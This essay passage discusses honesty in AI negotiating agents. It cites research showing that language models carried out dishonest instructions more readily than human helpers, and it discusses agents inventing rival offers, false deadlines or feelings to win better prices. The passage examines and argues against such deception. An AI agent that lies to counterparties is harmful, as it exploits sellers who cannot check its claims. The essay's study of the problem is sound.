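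Rules about what a principal may order will miss many cases, because he may never give the order. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report the results of die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported their own rolls, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. In another group, which only set the machine a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest.

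"Get me the best price you can" is a goal of the same kind. It lets the buyer profit if the agent invents a rival offer, without the buyer asking for the lie or even learning about it. The same temptation surely exists in bargaining, but the study's numbers may not apply there, because its participants were reporting die rolls and had no one to negotiate against.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest requests. A human agent may refuse an order they find shameful, which protects the other side even if no rule does. Warnings made the models more honest but usually didn't eliminate cheating, and warnings that named the forbidden act worked better than general appeals to ethics. An instruction such as "Never mention a rival buyer unless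 there is one" is therefore likely to prevent more dishonesty than "negotiate ethically".

### Fixed bans or good judgment

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They worry that a model trained on a narrow rule can learn something broader and worse. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Similarly, an agent forbidden to mention the owner's deadline might become evasive and fail to offer a quick sale when the owner wants one.

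They accept that rules make sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when judgment may not be reliable, or when people would have a reason to manipulate a model that lacks a firm commitment. A single lie in a car sale doesn't do severe harm. But the evidence on compliance gives reason to doubt agents' judgment when money is at stake, and a principal has a reason to argue that his case is an exception. He will say that all buyers lie, or that the seller is surely lying too. An agent that weighs such arguments case by case will sometimes be persuaded to lie.

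Fixed bans therefore work well for invented facts, false deadlines and posing as a human, because it is usually clear whether an agent has done one of these things and an honest agent has little need of them. Offers are better left to the model's judgment. The offer of $8,400 in three days was a decoy for an owner who could hand over the car at once, but a useful option for one who couldn't. A ban on making any offer that is worse than another would block it in both cases. Emotional appeals need both a ban and judgment. A developer can ban simulated feelings, but the model has to judge whether a true hardship is relevant and whether it has already said enough about it.

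Fixed bans also help the owner, because an owner can look up a published rule and complain if the agent breaks it, but can't inspect the agent's judgment.

### Does a scrupulous agent cost its principal money?

A buyer may reasonably ask why he should use an agent that won't bluff when others will. An agent seems to lose little by being scrupulous when it negotiates with other AI agents. Agents given ruthless instructions gained almost nothing from them in Project Swap, and lying was worth only about 3 per cent of the surplus in *PieArena*. Neither result shows what an agent could gain by lying to an unassisted person.

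An example with invented figures shows where such a gain would come from. Suppose 40 per cent of buyers have another car available at $8,600, and an owner who is sure of this lowers her price by $500. If agents mention another car only when there is one, those buyers save $500 and the others save nothing, an average of $200. If every agent claims its buyer has another car, an owner who knows this gives the claim a 40 per cent chance of being true. If she lowers her price in proportion, every buyer saves $200. The average is the same, but buyers who do have another car save $300 less than before. Lying helps buyers as a group only when sellers overestimate how often the claim is true.

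Private sellers probably believe such claims too often, so a scrupulous agent will sometimes get its principal a worse price. But getting the better price would have meant exploiting the seller's mistake, which the principal had no right to do.

An honest agent can also be more useful than a dishonest one to a buyer who really could buy another car, because the seller has reason to believe the agent when it says so. But the seller has to know that the agent is honest, and any agent can write "I'm not allowed to lie". A marketplace could solve this by showing which model an agent runs on and whether it has passed an independent test.

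Competition alone won't produce such agents. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. The threat of losing business protects people who can choose a different product, but the owner didn't choose the buyer's agent. If buyers prefer agents that lie to her, the developers who supply those agents will gain business.
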